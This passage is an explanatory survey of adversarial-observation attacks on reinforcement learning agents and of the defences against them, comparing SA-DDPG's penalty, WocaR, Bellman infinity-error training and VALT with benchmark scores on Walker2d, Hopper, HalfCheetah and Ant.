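The limit in the table is also an average. An actor can be very steady in most states and still respond sharply in the few where the robot is about to fall, and an attacker can steer the robot towards those states.

DQN's certificates avoid this gap between action and reward because they rule out any change of action. This is an advantage of choosing actions from a list, though a guaranteed score holds only for the starting conditions tested.

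### Learned attacks on hardened agents

The five attacks on SA-DDPG compute each alteration separately. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* tests the same penalty against attackers that are trained by reinforcement learning and can plan ahead. It uses PPO and SAC agents, and notes that DDPG doesn't appear to perform adequately on its four tasks. Each result is the median-performing agent's average over 20 episodes.

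In Walker2d, the PPO agent with the penalty scored 4,323 without an attack and at least 4,097 under every attack that didn't use reinforcement learning. Two attackers trained with SAC cut its score to 293 and 281. When the same two attack methods used PPO instead, the agent scored 4,101 and 3,967. An experimenter who trained the attackers only with PPO would have concluded that the penalty solved the problem.

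The penalty makes an agent respond consistently to similar observations, but it doesn't teach the agent to avoid situations where a mistake has serious consequences. The paper compares this to crossing a valley by one of two bridges. The short, narrow bridge is best in clear weather, but the longer, wider one is safer in fog, because even a person who walks steadily can fall off the narrow bridge.

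Zhang and Chen's team addressed this in 2021 by alternately training an agent and a learned attacker. This roughly doubles the number of environment steps. It is also poorly suited to off-policy methods, because the attacker learns from the behaviour of a fixed agent, while an off-policy agent keeps changing.

### Learning worst-case values

In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), which needs no separate attacker. The agent learns a second Q-value, which estimates the return if an attacker keeps interfering, and combines it with the ordinary Q-value when improving its policy. To compute the target for this second Q-value, the agent uses convex relaxation to find which actions an attacker could cause in the next state, then takes the lowest value among them. For example, if the mountain car's best next action has a value of −30, and an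 attacker could also make it coast (−31) but not push left (−38), the target uses −31.

An agent with a finite list of actions can find the lowest value by checking each one, but an agent with continuous actions has to search a whole region. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports that WocaR worked well with DQN, but that the paper's own attempt to combine it with SAC did not perform consistently across the four tasks. Worst-case training may therefore be easier for value-based agents, although one unsuccessful adaptation is weak evidence.

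The same paper retested WocaR with PPO. In Walker2d, the agent kept 3,791 of its 4,579 points under the strongest attack. In Ant, it scored 5,501 without an attack and at least 4,496 under attacks that didn't use reinforcement learning, but −637 under a learned attack. The researchers were proposing a competing method, so they may not have tuned WocaR as well as its inventors would have.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li et al., 2024) offers another explanation of Q-learning's weakness. It assumes that a small alteration, such as a change of one brightness level in Pong, doesn't normally change which action is truly best. Under that assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack. This doesn't contradict the three-state example in which no policy was best, because the attacker there could make any state look like any other.

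An agent with perfect Q-values would then be safe, so the exposure must come from errors in the estimates. Ordinary training reduces the average error, but an attacker looks for the largest one. Suppose one network's Q-values are wrong by 0.05 for every observation, while another's are wrong by 5 for one observation in 10,000 and otherwise exact. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025. If the action gap is 1, the first network's errors can never change the agent's choice, but the second's can, and an attacker who finds such an observation can use it repeatedly. Li and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce the largest violation of the Bellman equation, the "infinity-error" of the title, using an approximation that neural network training can minimise.

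DDPG's critic also learns by reducing an average squared error, so it should have the same weakness. But a DDPG agent takes the action its actor outputs, so correcting the critic's largest errors would not be enough. The actor would also have to respond correctly to every permitted observation.

### One critic for the agent and the attacker

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* extends worst-case training to agents that are more like DDPG. Its method, virtual alternative training (VALT), builds on SAC and uses the same symmetry as Russo and Proutiere's formula, in which the attacker's Q-values are the agent's with the sign reversed. A critic that estimates the agent's return under attack therefore also works for the attacker, so the attacker doesn't need its own training in the environment.

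The imagined attacker doesn't always choose the worst observation. In one version, VALT-SOFT, it chooses observation $\hat s$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big),$$

where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the value to the agent of acting on $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. If two permitted observations lead to values of 10 and 8, the attacker picks the worse one 88% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 55% of the time at $\alpha = 10$. In the other version, VALT-EPS, the attacker presents the worst observation with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random. The critic learns the agent's value under these attacks, and the actor learns to maximise it. For a fixed agent, the paper proves that repeated updates of the values converge for both versions.

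The table shows each agent's score without an attack and its lowest score under eight attacks, four of them learned.

| Task | SAC | SAC with penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 5,881 → 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 3,228 → 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
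| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

The VALT agents also trained with the penalty, except in Walker2d, so the second column is the right baseline in the other three tasks. In HalfCheetah, the penalty alone accounts for most of the drop in the score without an attack, and the EPS version of VALT more than doubled the score under attack. In Ant, the penalty made the actor steadier, but it still earned almost no reward under the strongest attack, and worst-case values helped considerably. In Walker2d, the penalty alone did best. So the most important weakness seems to differ between tasks, even for the same algorithm.

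Standard SAC lost only 7% of its reward in Hopper. Zhang and colleagues' standard DDPG agent lost 82% in the same task, with the same nominal attack budget and nearly the same starting score. The two papers used different implementations and may have scaled the observations differently, but the SAC agent also faced learned attackers and the DDPG agent did not. Both agents have an actor that learns from a Q-value critic, so that design alone can't explain DDPG's loss. The SAC paper mentions earlier work showing that SAC's bonus for randomness gives some protection against changes in dynamics and rewards. If the bonus also protects against false observations, that protection is unreliable, since standard SAC lost all its reward in HalfCheetah and Ant.

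VALT needed far less experience than training the agent and attacker in turns, taking 1 million steps in HalfCheetah and 3 million in Ant, compared with 10 million and 20 million for the PPO version of that approach. In Ant, training VALT-SOFT entirely on altered observations made the agent too pessimistic to learn properly, but an even mix of altered and accurate observations generally worked.

Worst-case training can also help an attacker, because a critic that has learned what happens under attack is a more accurate guide to harmful actions. SAC agents, especially those trained against an imagined or learned attacker, were sensitive to an attack that uses their own critic to steer them towards low-value actions. In Ant, this attack produced the lowest scores for both versions of VALT. Deleting the critic after training would have helped VALT-SOFT only a little, since the robust Sarsa attack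 still reduced its score to 3,088, compared with 2,757 for the critic attack.
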